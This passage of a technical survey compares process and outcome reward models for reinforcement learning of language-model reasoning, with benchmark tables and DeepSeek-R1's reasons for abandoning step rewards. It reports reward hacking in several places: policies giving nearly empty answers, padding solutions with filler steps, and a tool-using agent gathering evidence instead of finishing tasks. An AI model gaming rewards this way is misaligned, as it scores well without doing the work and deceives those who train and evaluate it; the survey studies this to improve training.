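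$$f_t = g_t + \beta h_t$$

where *g*ₜ combines the correctness scores of the steps so far, for example by multiplying them, and *h*ₜ is the predicted success probability. A sound but stuck solution with *g* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.2 scores 1.0 if β is 0.5, just ahead of a doubtful one with *g* = 0.6 and *h* = 0.7, which scores 0.95. With β = 1, the doubtful solution leads by 1.3 to 1.1. The formula leaves the choice between correct and useful steps to whoever sets β.

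The two scores come from separate output layers on one language model, and each has its own labels. DeepSeek-V3 provided the correctness labels by judging each step. For success probability, Chen and colleagues tried hard and soft labels from eight rollouts, and also tried using the solution's outcome as the label for every step. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics datasets when each reward model chose among 128, 256 or 512 solutions.

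| Underlying model | PRM, judge labels | PRM, rollout labels | BiRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.9% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 51.3% | 54.1% |

All three kinds of success labels helped. On 500 MATH problems with 512 candidates, the Qwen2.5-7B model reached 58.4% with correctness labels alone. Adding copied outcomes raised this to 61.1%, hard rollout labels to 62.8% and soft rollout labels to 63.4%. Some of the gain may come from averaging two imperfect predictions. Testing a model that averages two separate correctness scores would measure that part of the gain.

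Neither signal alone was clearly better for guided search. With Llama-3.1-8B and a budget of 100 samples, BiRM reached 46.1% on MATH, compared with 42.3% for the correctness PRM and 41.1% for an ORM. On GSM8K, the ORM, which in effect predicts success, guided the search better than the correctness PRM in 11 of 12 settings, but on MATH the correctness PRM was better in 11 of 12. The advantage of knowing how likely the policy is to succeed therefore seems to depend on the problems.

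In a test on PRMBench, the correctness model detected errors better early in a solution, and the success model did better later, when success is easier to predict. BiRM was better than both throughout. Chen and colleagues didn't use BiRM to train a policy.

### Training results by label source

Math-Shepherd reports the earliest of these training results with automatic step labels. Wang and colleagues trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The policy received a reward at the end of its solution when they used the ORM, and after every step when they used the Math-Shepherd PRM. They also compared rejection sampling, which trained the policy on its own solutions that reached the right answer.

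| Training | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 77.9% | 28.6% | 66.6% | 19.2% |
| Rejection sampling | 79.0% | 29.9% | 68.5% | 19.9% |
| PPO with the ORM | 81.8% | 31.3% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
| PPO with rollout-labelled PRM | 84.1% | 33.0% | 73.2% | 21.6% |

Step rewards were better in every column, though the ORM produced more than 60% of Mistral's gain on both datasets. The PRM also became less useful as the policy improved. Before training, choosing among 256 solutions to each MATH problem with the PRM gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After training, the PRM reached 41.1% and majority voting 42.3%, and the ORM also did worse than voting. Wang and colleagues concluded that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

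Reinforcement learning has a less impressive record with human step labels. In DeepMind's 2022 study, training with the human-labelled PRM did no better on final answers than training with the ORM. DeepMind's study and Math-Shepherd used different policies and algorithms, so their results don't show that rollout labels are better for training than human labels.

A 2026 study by Gadetsky and colleagues comes closer, but it compares human labels with uPRM's labels, which come from a language model's probabilities. They also trained policies with a verifiable reward, which checks only the final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did 4 points better on average with uPRM than with the verifiable reward. With the human-labelled PRM as the only reward, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B exploited its weaknesses so quickly that the researchers couldn't evaluate the results. For some other runs, they report accuracy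 just before this happened, which makes the reward models look better than they are.

The nearly empty responses in these experiments are an example of reward hacking, in which the policy finds outputs that score highly without being good solutions. None of these studies compares training the same policy with human labels and with rollout labels for the same solutions, so the effect of the choice of labels on reinforcement learning is still unknown.

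How training combines the step scores also affects hacking. If a policy is rewarded for the sum, it can increase its reward by adding harmless steps. A solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a sum of 1.9, and ten filler steps at 0.9 each raise that to 10.9. *Stop Summation* (2025) instead bases credit on the lowest score, which stays at 0.1 when the policy adds filler. A PRM used this way matched the performance of verifiable rewards with 30% as many training steps, and did better still when a few problems also had answer checks. The method delays hacking but doesn't prevent it, since hacking still occurred when Gadetsky and colleagues used it.

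Scoring a solution by its lowest step score makes sense when the scores measure correctness, because an argument fails if one step is wrong. It works less well when they measure progress, because a later step may make up for an unlucky one, and the lowest score reflects only the setback.

### Why DeepSeek gave up PRMs in training

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model without any step rewards. The first version, R1-Zero, learned only from whether its final answer was right and its output had the required format. For each question the policy wrote 16 solutions, and training compared each solution's reward *r* with the others':

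$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four of the 16 solutions are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, each right solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same value, so training discourages correct early steps whenever the solution later goes wrong. Even so, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

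*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a small step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since labels from models may be unsatisfactory and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, using a PRM as a reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and the PRM must then be retrained, which takes more resources.

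The team still found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and helpful in guided search, but said that in large-scale training the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation. It gave no figures for this, and added that its failures don't prove that PRMs can't produce good reasoning models.

The objection that steps are undefined is stronger against correctness labels than against progress labels, since OmegaPRM's rollouts could start even from half an equation. Correctness is hard to assign when a model writes down an idea, doubts it and starts again. The objection to automatic labels is now somewhat weaker, because PRMs trained on labels from judges and filtered rollouts find errors far better than Math-Shepherd's PRM does.

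Reward hacking is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on where the labels come from. PRMs trained on rollout labels and on human labels are both learned models, so a policy can exploit the mistakes of either. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided all learned reward models, including outcome-based ones. It used them for general requests, such as those where helpfulness matters, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer training on a preference model could also lead to hacking.

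### Step rewards in training since then

Outcome rewards remain the leading approach to training language models to reason, according to *ConsensusBench* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which describes answer checks as low in noise and highly resistant to reward hacking. Researchers are still actively studying step rewards, and the labels for newer ones come mostly from models and answer keys.

Yan and colleagues derive their labels from intermediate conclusions that correct solutions share, such as a particular equation. Several models solve each problem, and GPT-5.2 extracts the shared conclusions from the correct solutions. A program then checks which of these a new solution contains. In one version, the reward is the average of the final-answer score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the share of conclusions reached. A solution that reaches six of eight conclusions but gives a wrong answer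 gets 0.375, whereas an outcome reward would be 0.

They report that adding this reward consistently improved on training with outcomes alone. The reward measures progress along solution paths that other models have taken, so a valid but unusual solution may miss several of the intermediate conclusions. It also gives credit for a conclusion stated without justification. In a second version, any right answer earns the full reward, and the conclusions count only when the answer is wrong. This avoids penalizing unusual solutions that reach the right answer, and it removes the incentive to accumulate intermediate conclusions and delay the answer.

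Outside mathematics, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos with software tools, using a judge's scores for individual turns as the step reward. When that reward had a fixed weight, the model did worse on all but one type of task than it did with outcome rewards alone. After about 30 updates, its step rewards kept rising while its outcomes got worse. It kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before delivering a result.

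The researchers then reduced the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. On the Fine Cut task, this raised the score 0.141 above the untrained model's, compared with 0.050 for outcome rewards alone. Step rewards seem to have helped early on, when the model seldom finished a task, but done harm once it could earn them instead of finishing.

Some methods use step labels in training without rewarding the policy for each step. *Recycling Failures* (2026) uses a PRM to locate the wrong steps in failed solutions and builds the training signal from them. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes PROF, which removes training samples on which the PRM and the ORM disagree. Rizvi and colleagues use SPARE's judge labels to choose pairs of solutions for preference training. The preferred solution must have both the right answer and a higher share of correct steps. When the answer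 is also checked, a policy gains less by exploiting errors in the step labels alone.

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to judge steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a model reads a solution, writes out its checks, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on that last prediction, but careful checking makes the prediction more accurate, so training also improves the step labels. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels reached an F1 of 85.2 on ProcessBench, higher than every trained PRM in the comparison.
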